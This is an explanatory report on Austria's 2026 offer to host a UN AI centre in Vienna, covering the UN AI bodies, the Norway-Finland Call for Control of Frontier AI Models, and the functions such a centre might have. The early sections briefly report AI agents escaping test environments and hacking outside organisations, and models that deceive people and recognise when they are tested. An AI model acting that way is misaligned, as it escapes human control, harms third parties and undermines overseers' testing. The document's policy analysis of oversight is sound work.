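# Austria's proposal for a United Nations AI centre in Vienna

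## What had the United Nations done about AI before Austria made its offer?

In autumn 2026 the Austrian government, led by Chancellor Christian Stocker, called for international control of artificial intelligence (AI) under the United Nations and offered Vienna as the seat of an international AI centre. Austria first presented the offer on 28 October and repeated it in November. The centre does not yet exist, and its mandate, size, funding and legal form are questions for 2027.

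The UN had two bodies for AI when Austria made its offer. Both were just over a year old, and neither can make rules. Five weeks before the offer, a group of governments had asked UN members to consider something stronger for the most advanced systems. Austria joined the group soon afterwards.

### Frontier models become a security matter

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and answer a medical question, whereas older AI systems did one job each. Companies also run these models as agents, which are programs that take a goal and carry out the steps themselves, including running code and using other computers. Frontier models become ordinary within about a year, so a treaty that named particular models would date quickly. This is one reason proposals tend to use capability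 thresholds, which are agreed levels of ability in a model that trigger a duty or a consultation.

Governments had discussed the dangers of such models for some years, mostly outside the UN. Participants in the 2023 AI Safety Summit warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025). A concrete case came in July 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their models had also hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. These incidents are awkward for a security ministry because they began in the companies' own tests, with no criminal gang or hostile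 state to blame.

More warnings followed in September. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance of this above 10 per cent. Days later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. These are opinions, and people who sell a product may have mixed motives for calling it dangerous. Anews noted in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) that Norwegian AI researchers disagreed about the specific risks and the pace of development. Still, Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, gave the companies' concerns as his reason for acting.

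Access to the models had also become a worry, and Austria acted on it early. In June the United States moved to block foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone outside the United States (The Next Web, 2026). Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, then wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, proposing that the EU explore bringing Anthropic to Europe. He promised "legal certainty" and market access but did not say how any of it would work (Aaj TV, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, 2026). Within about four months, Austria went from courting a frontier developer to asking for international control of frontier models. These positions are consistent, because a country can fear both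 that a foreign company's model will break into its systems and that a foreign government will cut off its access to that model.

### Two UN bodies that advise and discuss

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, first raised AI rules in the General Assembly in 2017. The work that led to the present bodies began with his High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts and law-makers, which published its report *Governing AI for Humanity* in 2024. Its best-known finding is that 118 of the UN's 193 member states belonged to none of the significant international initiatives on AI governance, while seven, all developed, belonged to every one (Lennon, *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*).

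The advisory body wrote that there were "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" for AI, but it found no coordinated framework that covered the whole world. Many ideas for filling this gap existed. Natorski cites a survey by Maas and Villalobos that had mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions by 2023. He concludes that, in the years up to mid-2025, companies, researchers and campaigners took part in meetings in large numbers, but states kept the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiation and the implementation. He also finds that the international commitments states produced were soft law, which has no binding legal force.

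In 2024 the member states adopted the Pact for the Future and its annex, the Global Digital Compact, which together gave the UN a mandate to work on AI governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly used that mandate to set up two bodies through a resolution that all member states endorsed.

One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel). Its 40 members serve as individual experts and do not represent their governments. They publish a report every year assessing existing research on AI's capabilities, risks and effects. The Scientific Panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. The General Assembly wanted assessments that are useful for policy but do not prescribe it, so the Scientific Panel may tell governments how strong the evidence for a danger is, but not what to do about it. The Assembly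 also gave it no right to enter a company's premises or demand access to a model.

The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of all member states, which companies, scientists and civil society groups also attend. It receives the Scientific Panel's annual report. According to Lennon, its purposes are to share good practice, make national approaches to AI governance work together, and share information on significant AI incidents. Governments can attend without accepting new obligations, and the Dialogue has no inspectors or sanctions. The General Assembly limited both bodies to non-military AI.

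Being able to take part was a real gain for the 118 states outside every earlier initiative. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said in support of the new arrangement, "AI's impact is global, but its governance is not." He also called the two bodies "building blocks", which suggests he expected more to come.

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Ahead of the meeting, in June, the Scientific Panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", and that the technology was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. In Geneva the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, said he saw no sign of a slowdown. He added that tests had shown that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when they are being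 tested. The second ability matters for international oversight because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

According to the United Nations' account of the meeting, Guterres used his speech to ask countries to align how they test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. He said that "a patchwork of incompatible rules" would otherwise raise costs and protect nobody. He wanted people to make the final decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, and to answer for them. He also asked governments to adopt an AI Child Safety Pledge. Under the pledge, companies could not release a system that children can access without child-specific testing and independent oversight, and they would have to prevent their AI from generating sexual images of children and ensure that it connects a child in distress to a human being. He asked the large AI companies to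 publish their use of carbon, water and land, and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.

The most concrete result was a network for exchange and cooperation on AI capacity building, which more than 20 countries supported and which was meant to help poorer countries gain access to the technology. The rest were appeals by the Secretary-General, which governments and companies are free to ignore. Control of frontier models was one subject among many. The next Global Dialogue, in New York, is not until May 2027, which is slow for a field in which, that same July, test agents were breaking into other organisations' computers.

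The Scientific Panel moved faster, releasing its first thematic brief, a shorter paper between the annual reports, on 21 September 2026. The brief covered AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Guterres welcomed it the same day and encouraged outside experts to engage with the panel, including the frontier AI companies and the AI safety institutes, which are national government bodies that test advanced models. He could only encourage them, and the panel depends on the companies' willingness to share much of the best evidence about frontier models.

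### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Also on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) ("the Call"). The full text is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. The Call begins with AI's promise for science and the economy, then turns to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. It insists that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and makes three demands.

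The signatories' first demand is that companies develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. A company can promise to test its models, but only a government can make testing mandatory, and the signatories do not spell out who would do so.

The second is addressed to governments and regional organisations. The signatories want them to develop and coordinate common standards, report serious safety incidents to one another, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The last request responds to the complaint behind the 2024 report, that a few rich states were settling the matter among themselves.

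The third demand, which is the one relevant to Austria's proposal, is that UN member states "build on existing international mechanisms" and explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Verification means checking that a state or company does what it has declared or promised, rather than trusting it to. Such an institution would go well beyond the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. But "explore" is one of the mildest verbs in diplomacy, and the reference to existing mechanisms would allow a government to extend an old body rather than pay for a new one.

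The Call is not binding and does not create a new body. Its signatories also specify no thresholds and set up no global testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026). Some newspapers wrote of "binding" safety measures, but these are measures the signatories want, not ones the Call imposes. The signatories did not ask for a pause or a slowdown, although several heads of AI companies had called for slower development only days before.

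Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material. Stubb told Politico that he and Støre would prefer a new body like the IAEA within the UN framework, enikos.gr reported in *AI*. But he wanted to leave open whether it would belong to the UN, so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN label. Støre said in the same interview that he would be glad to see the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20, two clubs of large economies, take the matter up. They were thus less committed to placing the new body within the UN than Austria later was.

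Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries stood behind the Call at its launch, by the count in the Finnish presidency's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Press reports of 21 or 22 countries probably come from counting signatures: Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and one signatory, Ursula von der Leyen, leads the European Commission. The others came from

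- Europe: Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova;
- the Middle East and Asia: Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Singapore;
- Africa, North America and the Pacific: Kenya, South Africa, Canada and Australia.

Austria was an early supporter of the Call but not one of its initiators. The Call came out on Monday 21 September without Austria on the launch list, but the country joined at almost the same time. *KI-Regulierung*, published on the Austrian newspaper site krone.at as the UN's general debate was about to open on Tuesday 22 September, included Austria among the signatories, citing the Federal Chancellery. Austria made its offer of a seat five weeks later.

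The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call when Stanciuc (2026) reported on it in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, a day before the UN Security Council was to meet. Most of the companies linked to the July incidents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, are American, so the Call's first demand fell mainly on firms whose government had not signed.

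Guterres welcomed the Call within hours and repeated its third demand almost word for word. *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) also reports that on 16 September he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. His support gave the idea standing inside the UN, but member states decide whether to create an institution.

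Campaigners were less enthusiastic. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of AI, welcomed the leaders' appeals that week but wanted practical solutions because of the urgency. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected more sharply in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, carried by the Swiss financial site cash.ch. In his view, politicians are losing control of the companies, not the technology. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, whereas the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and the laws against hacking. He thought prison sentences for executives, or fines in the billions, would quickly end the recklessness.

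Spielkamp is right about the time, and existing hacking laws seem to cover the July incidents. But his remedy depends on the United States and the European Union choosing to prosecute, and it would not help other governments, such as Kenya's or Austria's, find out what a new model can do before its release. The two approaches are compatible.

Pressure for a new body grew in October. On the 13th, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI models with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a registry of significant security incidents. Report.az, in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), contrasted the letter with a September accord in which six American companies promised the White House they would take voluntary safety measures, with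 no formal enforcement. The scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. But Virkkunen had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, even though the president of her Commission had signed the Call.

By then more governments had taken an interest in the Call. Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online meeting about it on 28 October, according to *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), a Calea Europeană report citing the Norwegian government's website. Romania, which was not on the launch list, sent its foreign minister. Attending is a weaker commitment than signing, but the Call now had a large enough following for somebody to ask where a new institution might be based. Austria presented its offer that same day.

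## What exactly did Austria propose?

Austria's offer to host an AI centre "under the umbrella of the United Nations" ("the Vienna centre") came without a statute or budget. So far the proposal consists of press statements, a presentation at an online meeting, part of a speech and some remarks by the chancellor, and these do not all describe the same thing.

### The announcement of 28 October

Stocker announced the plan on Wednesday 28 October in the Kronen Zeitung, an Austrian tabloid. He told the paper that Austrians should not fear AI but give it a framework that eases people's fears and provides security, and that Vienna, as a UN headquarters city, was "the ideal location". Krone's *Chancellor Wants to Bring UN AI Center to Vienna* set the tone for much of the later coverage. Its reporter wrote that oversight of AI was now to move to Vienna, as oversight of nuclear energy had before.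 The reporter also wrote that the city was offering exactly the institution the Call demanded, one that sets standards, checks models and warns when systems cross dangerous thresholds.

That was the newspaper's interpretation. In the quotations Krone printed, neither Stocker nor Pröll promised oversight or an alarm. Stocker spoke of a framework, and Pröll of global governance that was taking shape "right now".

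The Federal Chancellery issued its own statement the same day, which 5min.at's *Österreich will KI-Zentrum der Vereinten Nationen nach Wien holen* reported. In it, Stocker described the centre in very general terms, as a place where people from all over the world would explore AI's potential, understand its risks and help shape its future. Pröll was more specific, saying he wanted states, scientists and businesses to work together in Vienna on standards for safe and trustworthy AI.

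The most technical sentence came from the Chancellery, which said a centre in Vienna "could" provide technical expertise, "for instance" on evaluating AI models, on standards and on confidence-building measures (steps states take to reassure one another, such as exchanging information). The Chancellery gave these as examples of what a centre might do and did not commit itself to any of them.

The government gave two reasons for wanting a centre. The first was that AI posed risks to security, democracy and fundamental rights that no state could handle alone (Schwarz-Goerlich, 2026, *Österreich schlägt Wien als Sitz für UN-KI-Zentrum vor*, Reuters). The Chancellery argued that AI had gone from a purely economic subject to a geopolitical security question that the UN Security Council was now also dealing with. The second reason was influence. Pröll said that the course for global AI governance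 was being set now and that Austria wanted to help set it.

Beate Meinl-Reisinger, the foreign minister, supported the plan. She belongs to the liberal party NEOS, while Stocker and Pröll belong to the conservative ÖVP. She also warned against machines deciding over life and death in war and asked for internationally binding rules on AI weapons. Her remarks appeared alongside the offer, but she did not present weapons rules as one of the centre's tasks, and for now they are best treated as a separate Austrian demand. Austria has made the regulation of AI weapons a priority for its two-year term on the Security Council, which begins in January 2027. The Global Dialogue, the forum to which Austria wants to take its plan for the centre, covers only non-military AI.

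### The leaders' meeting

Pröll presented the offer at the "High-Level Virtual Meeting on the Control of Frontier AI Models", which Stubb and Støre had convened to follow up on the Call. News.at reported that he spoke on Tuesday, but the Chancellery and the Romanian foreign minister dated the meeting to Wednesday 28 October.

By 23 October, the Call had grown to 33 leaders from 31 countries, News.at reported, citing figures from the Finnish presidency. The United States and China had still not joined.

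Sources differ slightly on how many attended on 28 October. Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance* reports nearly 30 nations, while Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate* reports more than 30 heads of state, heads of government and ministers. The Norwegian government is the better source because it was one of the two organisers, and it counted 31. That matches the number of countries behind the Call, though the two lists may not be identical. The term "leaders" was also loose, since Austria sent only a state secretary.

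According to Deschide.md, a Moldovan news site, the participants discussed

- areas in which states could cooperate on the control and oversight of frontier models;
- how all countries, including those without such models, could trust that the models are safe and secure;
- steps towards a common framework of principles that every state could accept and the developers could apply.

The last of these is a tall order for a group that includes neither of the two countries where most frontier developers work.

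Moldova was in the middle of a large cyberattack that day, which its authorities thought AI had probably made easier, and President Maia Sandu was convening her National Security Council. She used the meeting to ask for cooperation that would give states access to the tools and expertise to defend themselves against such attacks. Calea Europeană reported that Dan Neculăescu, the Romanian foreign minister, also spoke about cyber threats, along with disinformation and military uses of AI, and offered Romanian expertise, particularly in thematic groups. Both governments wanted practical help and a share in the work, which either a centre in Vienna or a much looser arrangement might provide.

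*Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, a Romanian report in Cotidianul based on the Norwegian government's website, gives the main points of the joint statement Stubb and Støre issued at the end. Støre said that AI was already changing lives and creating opportunities, but that the participants agreed governments could not ignore the warnings about its potential risks. Stubb stressed that several countries had now come together on the matter. Experts from interested states are next to study how to make AI use safer and to discuss possible international mechanisms.

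The meeting produced a round of expert talks but no decision to found an institution. Cotidianul's account of the joint statement does not mention Austria's offer. Austria had made the offer only that day, and the organisers had not yet decided whether they wanted a new body, so the omission is hardly a snub. The expert talks would be an obvious place for Austria to look for partners.

### What Geoffrey Hinton endorsed

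That evening Stocker and Pröll went to TEDAI Vienna, an AI conference in the Hofburg palace, and met Hinton and the Austrian software developer Peter Steinberger on the sidelines. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made today's neural networks possible. Since leaving Google in 2023, he has warned publicly about AI and argued for more safety research and binding rules. The Chancellery put his approval in the headline of its press release the next morning, APA-OTS's *Nobelpreisträger Geoffrey Hinton begrüßt Österreichs Vorstoß für KI-Zentrum in Wien* (2026).

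The release quotes him in English as saying that "AI is developing faster than our ability to control it" and that "no single country or company can manage these risks alone". He therefore welcomed "every serious effort to build international cooperation on AI safety". His only sentence about Austria came next: "Austria's initiative is an important contribution to that."

Hinton endorsed the initiative, but only narrowly. He welcomed "every serious effort", which would include a Swiss or a Kenyan one. He did not mention Vienna as a seat or comment on what the centre should do, whom it should answer to or whether it should belong to the UN. There was no design for him to endorse. He clearly supports some kind of international institution, since two weeks earlier he had signed the scientists' letter calling for an oversight body. The body in that letter has a much more definite job than anything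 the Austrian government has described.

Others exaggerated Hinton's words. Stocker called the endorsement "a strong signal for Vienna". Pröll kept closer to the original in his own speech three weeks later. According to the release on that speech, Hinton welcomed the initiative as an important contribution to international cooperation.

Steinberger had an even smaller part. He created OpenClaw, a well-known project for AI agents, and has worked at OpenAI since February. Vindobona counted him among the initiative's supporters, but the Chancellery claimed only that he had talked with the two politicians about how Austria can attract and keep AI talent and how good rules and innovation go together, according to a press release distributed by APA-OTS. Pröll said he was glad that an Austrian had been at the table.

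### What changed in November

Kleine Zeitung's *Österreich will KI-Zentrum der Vereinten Nationen nach Wien holen* noted that Pröll had only recently been given the task of writing a new AI strategy for Austria when he presented the offer. He called the centre "a first building block" of that strategy. On 19 November he outlined the strategy in a speech titled "Kipppunkt" (tipping point) at the Austrian National Library.

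The outline has 15 fields of action, and the centre is one of the five proposals that Pröll put first. APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026), the release on the speech, lists it between a plan to bring TikTok's European business into European ownership and a national programme for AI in machines and factories. Another of the five is a European community for computing power, modelled on the coal and steel community of the 1950s, in which states would pool part of their capacity. Austria is looking for partner states for that project too, so its diplomats will be seeking support for two AI institutions at the same time.

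The speech gave the fullest description of the centre so far. It would be a place to collect independent scientific findings, for international experts to study what powerful AI systems can do, and for states to find a common basis for responsible decisions. Collecting findings is close to what the Scientific Panel already does, but studying capabilities goes further. The release described AI for peace and development as a "possible orientation" for the centre. The Chancellery had not mentioned development in October. Including it may help interest poorer countries, whose votes count in the General Assembly, though the government did not give this as its reason.

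Pröll said the centre was about understanding the technology better, recognising risks in time and building trust between states, and "expressly not about new bans or additional regulation".

Around 20 November, news of a firmer-sounding Austrian position spread abroad. The Russian tabloid Life.ru reported in *Канцлер Австрии призвал установить международный контроль над ИИ* that the Austrian chancellor, Stocker, had called for international control of AI. In the article, Stocker argues that AI will be one of the key technologies of the century, with effects far beyond the IT industry, and that it develops too fast for single states to devise effective rules. He says he had proposed that "the body drawing up these rules" could have its seat in Vienna under the UN.

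If Stocker said this, he had in mind a body that writes rules, whereas his state secretary, Pröll, told an audience in Vienna within a day or so of the remark that the centre was not about regulation. Life.ru printed the quotation in Russian without saying where or to whom Stocker had spoken, and a translator could easily have turned "framework" or "standard" into "rule". The rest of the article retells the events of 28 October. The quotation shows that the chancellor may see the centre differently from Pröll, but it doesn't establish that the government has changed its offer.

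### Next steps and open points

The Austrian government has committed to talking to partners from all regions of the world in the months after October and to developing the initiative with the responsible UN bodies. In 2027 it wants to have a concept for the centre's tasks, structure and financing, which it will then take to the Global Dialogue.

Austria aims to submit a finished concept to the Global Dialogue within 2027, according to 5min.at. Krone wrote only that the concept should be ready in 2027 and would go to the Dialogue afterwards. The Dialogue's New York session in May 2027 coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. To use that session, Austria would have to finish its consultations and write the concept within about six months of making the offer. Pröll's national AI strategy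 is also due in the first half of 2027. If the concept were ready only in the autumn, Austria would miss the chance to present it to diplomats from all 193 member states in New York.

Even if the proposal were well received in New York, governments would still have to decide in another forum to found and fund the centre.

Most of what a government would want to know before joining is open:

- **Tasks.** The October and November statements overlap on examining AI models. The Chancellery and Pröll spoke of standards in October, while the November release on the centre has no mention of them.
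- **Size.** The government has not said how large the centre would be, so it could mean a secretariat of a dozen people or a laboratory with several hundred.
- **Cost and payer.** Krone reported in October that the government had not named a funder, and in November financing was still among the points that the Chancellery wanted to settle with the Foreign Ministry and international partners.
- **Legal form.** "Under the umbrella of the United Nations" has no fixed legal meaning. It could describe an office of the UN Secretariat, or a separate organisation with its own treaty and only an agreement linking it to the UN.
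- **Membership.** The centre could be open to all UN members from the start or begin with the countries behind the Call. Pröll wants businesses to take part in the work on standards, but he has not said whether they would have a vote, a seat or only an invitation.
- **Opening date.** The year 2027 is the target for a document. There is no date for the centre itself.

The list of open points is long, but not unusual for an offer at this stage. Leaving them open has an advantage for Austria, because states that want a small research centre and states that want inspectors can both agree to talks. The drawback is that governments do not yet have a specific plan to accept.

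The UN has not decided on the centre, as News.at noted after the announcement. Neither the Chancellery's releases nor the reports by Schwarz-Goerlich, Krone and News.at mention the UN or another government replying to Austria's offer. Guterres welcomed the Call before Austria made the offer, though some coverage sets his welcome beside the Austrian plan. The closest thing to a response from another government came from Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, who advised leaders at their meeting to start with practical cooperation rather than new international structures.

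## Would the centre make rules, or only study AI?

Austrian politicians have asked for binding international rules on AI, but one of them has promised that the Vienna centre will not regulate. These positions are compatible if another body makes the rules. The centre would then be more modest than October's headlines suggested. For example, the tabloid Heute ran the headline *Kanzler will weltweite KI-Kontrolle nach Wien holen* ("Chancellor wants to bring worldwide AI control to Vienna"), but its reporter described only common standards.

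### What Austrian politicians have said since July

Pröll made the strongest call for rules, before any plan for a centre was public. At the first Global Dialogue in Geneva he called for "a binding international framework", according to OTS's *Pröll setzt sich in Genf für globale KI-Regeln ein* (2026). He argued that if governments waited until every effect in the Scientific Panel's report was proven beyond doubt, it might be too late to act. He also met Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, to discuss how to enforce standards for responsible AI worldwide. Much of his appeal concerned children, and Austria joined 16 other states and six international organisations in a coalition for children's rights in the age of AI.

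Stocker was nearly as firm in New York in September. In an interview with the news agency APA, published in Kleine Zeitung as *Stocker unterstützt UNO-Bemühungen für KI-Regelwerk*, he supported the UN's efforts to create a rulebook for AI. He wanted it to apply internationally and keep decisions with human beings.

By the end of October, when Austria made its offer, the language had softened to standards, expertise and confidence-building, but the reports differ on one important word. Schwarz-Goerlich quoted Pröll as saying that the course for global AI "Regulierung" (regulation) was being set, while 5min.at and Krone use "governance" in the same sentence, a wider term that includes meetings and voluntary codes. The Chancellery probably wrote "governance" and Reuters put it into plainer German.

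Something similar may have happened to Stocker's remark that "the body drawing up these rules" could sit in Vienna, which is recorded only in Russian. Life.ru published it on 13 November. Six days later, in his speech at the National Library, Pröll ruled out new bans and additional regulation.

In a statement on 20 November (OTS's *Kugler*, 2026), Gudrun Kugler, the ÖVP's human rights spokeswoman in parliament, welcomed the speech and called for international rules and effective control mechanisms. She thought a centre in Vienna would let smaller states help shape those rules. Markus Gstöttner, the party's general secretary, had given the centre another purpose on the evening of the speech. The ÖVP's *Gstöttner* (2026) presents it as a way for Europe to gain more control over its data. A UN body open to every region would be an odd way to do that. Pröll's agenda places the centre next to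 his plans for European computing power and for TikTok, and Gstöttner seems to have mixed up the three.

Kugler and Gstöttner do not speak for the government, but they do speak for the chancellor's party. Within a day of the speech, they had described the centre in two ways that Pröll had not.

### Can the statements be reconciled?

Voluntary standards are the easiest way to reconcile Stocker's and Pröll's statements. A voluntary standard is an agreed description of how to do something, such as how to test a model for hacking ability or what to put in an incident report, that nobody has to follow. In German, a collection of technical standards is also called a "Regelwerk", the word Stocker used in New York. A body that writes standards could therefore be drawing up the rules Stocker mentioned without regulating anybody in Pröll's sense.

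This reading fits the October statements, but it has two weaknesses. First, voluntary standards do not always stay voluntary, because governments can write them into laws and purchasing contracts. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a company that follows the recognised European standards is presumed to comply with the law. A company might well see a Vienna standard as additional regulation, regardless of who passed the law behind it. Second, a voluntary standard is not the binding framework Pröll asked for in July.

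Pröll's statements would fit better with a division of labour in which states negotiate binding rules among themselves and the centre supplies the facts. This matches his November description of the centre as where states find "a common basis for responsible decisions", and he could still want binding rules made elsewhere.

At a conference on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called on member states to create an international framework within a year, beginning with shared safety rules, the testing of AI systems and basic requirements for independent oversight. TASR's *Guterres vyzval na spoločné pravidlá pre bezpečné používanie AI*, a Slovak agency report based on AFP, also gives AFP's view that international regulation is unlikely for now because the United States and China are competing for the lead in AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year and can only recommend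 the subject to his successor. If states did agree on a framework by late 2027, it would arrive at about the time Austria's concept for the centre is due, and testing would be an obvious task to give Vienna.

The division of labour does not fit the sentence in Life.ru, where the body in Vienna draws up the rules itself.

The difference is probably partly due to audience. In Geneva, Pröll spoke to diplomats, largely about protecting children. In November he spoke to about 300 guests from politics, business, science and religion, according to News.at, and he also promised company founders fewer national rules. He does not object to bans in general, since the same speech included a social media ban for children under 14.

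For now, the government most likely wants a centre that studies AI and perhaps writes voluntary standards, while states make any binding rules elsewhere. This is based on the most recent statement by the politician in charge, which his office published in German. The evidence that the centre would make rules itself is mainly one translated sentence. The position could still change, since the Chancellery labelled its *KI-Agenda* (Bundeskanzleramt, 2026) a "political discussion draft" and will only start to work through the technical, legal and financial questions in spring 2027.

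### Six functions, from pooling science to enforcement

An international centre could do at least six jobs that need very different powers, access and staff, so "making rules" and "studying AI" are both rather broad descriptions.

Pooling science is the least demanding role. Experts read published research and summarise what it shows and how certain the findings are. They need no legal powers and no access to anyone's AI models, and they can keep their university posts while a small secretariat supports them. The Scientific Panel already does this, so the founders of a Vienna centre that did nothing else would have to explain what the centre added.

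To write voluntary standards, the centre would need a procedure for states, companies and scientists to agree on a text. It would also need engineers who know how AI developers work, and most of those engineers are employed by the developers. This would give the companies considerable influence over the standards. The centre could publish the standards but not enforce them, so their effect would depend on how widely companies or governments adopted them.

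The centre could evaluate a model after release as an ordinary customer, but to warn anyone in time it would need access before release, and usually deeper access than a customer gets. It would also need computing power, secure premises, and specialists in fields such as hacking and biology, whom AI companies also want to hire. Its right to test a model could come from a contract, which the company could decline to sign, or from a national law requiring the company to allow testing.

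Before the centre could receive incident reports, it would need a definition of a serious incident, a reporting deadline, a confidential channel and staff who can judge a report at short notice. Companies will also want to know whether a regulator or a court could use their reports against them. A voluntary system would need no legal powers, but it would miss the companies with the most to hide. OpenAI disclosed its July incident itself, but another company might have kept quiet.

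The centre could verify a commitment only if somebody had promised something precise enough to check, for example that no model above a certain threshold goes on sale without agreed safeguards. Inspectors would also need a right to see records, question staff and perhaps enter a data centre. The state concerned would have to grant that right, normally in a treaty or a separate agreement. The centre would also need strict secrecy rules, because its inspectors would see information that rival companies and intelligence services would pay for.

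Enforcing rules means ordering a company or state to stop breaking them, or punishing it if it does not. States rarely give an international body this power. The UN Security Council can impose binding measures on all UN members, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Enforcement would probably stay with national governments and, in Europe, with the EU.

The table compares these functions with what Austrian officials have said about the centre and with the institution that the signatories of the Call want UN members to explore.

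| Function | Austrian statements about the centre | The institution in the Call |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling science | Yes, in November | Not mentioned |
| Writing voluntary standards | Yes in October, not mentioned in November | Yes, it would set standards |
| Evaluating models | Yes, as an example in October and as the study of capabilities in November | Not among its tasks; the signatories ask companies to accept independent evaluation |
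| Receiving incident reports | Not mentioned, though confidence-building measures could include it | Not among its tasks; the signatories ask governments to inform one another |
| Verifying commitments | Not mentioned, except by comparison with the nuclear agencies | Yes, it would "enable" verification |
| Enforcing | No | No |

Standards are the only one of the six functions that both the Call and Austria's proposal clearly include, and the November description of the centre omits them. The Austrian statements do not mention verification, the most ambitious part of the Call, as a task. Krone's reporter was therefore too generous in writing that Vienna was offering exactly what the Call demands.

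Oversight comes up only in the comparison with the IAEA and the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that runs the monitoring network for the treaty banning nuclear tests. On 28 October, 5min.at reported the Chancellery's reasoning that these two bodies showed Vienna's expertise in overseeing sensitive technologies under international law. The next day's press release, distributed by APA-OTS, said only that they had long experience in handling complex technologies responsibly. In both versions, the Chancellery then proposed technical expertise for the AI centre and did not mention inspections. Vindobona wrote that the centre could be a technical oversight and testing authority similar to the IAEA, but no Austrian official has used those words.

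The Call's third task for its institution is to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The place Pröll describes, where states find a common basis for decisions, is fairly close to this. Convening states takes little legal power, but somebody has to know that a model has crossed the threshold. That requires evaluation and incident reports, the two functions that the signatories assigned to others.

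In November, APA-OTS mentioned "AI for peace and development" as a possible orientation for the centre, which does not fit anywhere in the table. The phrase suggests helping countries to use AI, say in farming or disaster relief, rather than checking what companies build. A centre could do both, but they need different staff, and a small budget might not cover both. A government that joined for the development projects might also have little interest in paying for model tests.

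### A hypothetical case: a model crosses a threshold

In this invented example, states have agreed on a capability threshold, though no such threshold exists in reality. A model crosses it when it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A company finds in its own tests that its new model can do this, and it plans to release the model in six weeks.

An advisory centre would probably hear about the model on release day, from the company's publication or the press. Its experts would gather outside researchers' findings and write a careful brief on the danger, as the Scientific Panel did on loss of control in September. Governments would receive the brief some weeks after criminals had gained access to the model. If the company kept the model for its own use and published nothing, the centre might never learn of it.

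An evaluating centre with an access agreement could use the six weeks to run its own tests and confirm or dispute the company's result. The founders would have to decide beforehand who gets the findings. If only the company does, other governments gain nothing. If every member state receives the full report, those that run hacking operations could use its description of how the model breaks in. A sensible compromise would be to tell all members that the model had crossed the threshold, but give the technical details only to the company and its home government. Members could then meet before the release and warn hospitals and power companies to close the most likely security gaps.

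The company could still release the model on schedule. It could also have refused access at the start, leaving the evaluating centre in much the same position as the advisory one until it could buy a subscription to the released model.

With a verifying centre, the company's home state would already have promised that no model above the threshold would go on sale without agreed safeguards. Inspectors would check whether the company had reported its result on time, whether the model on its servers was the one it had tested, and whether the safeguards were switched on. If they were not, the centre would report a breach to its members. Even this centre could not stop the release, though the home government could. If that government did nothing, other states would at least have an established breach to cite when restricting the model in their own markets.

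None of the three centres writes rules. They differ in what they can observe, and the verifying centre also depends on a promise that states have made elsewhere. States could meet in all three cases, as the Call's signatories want, but they would have very different information.

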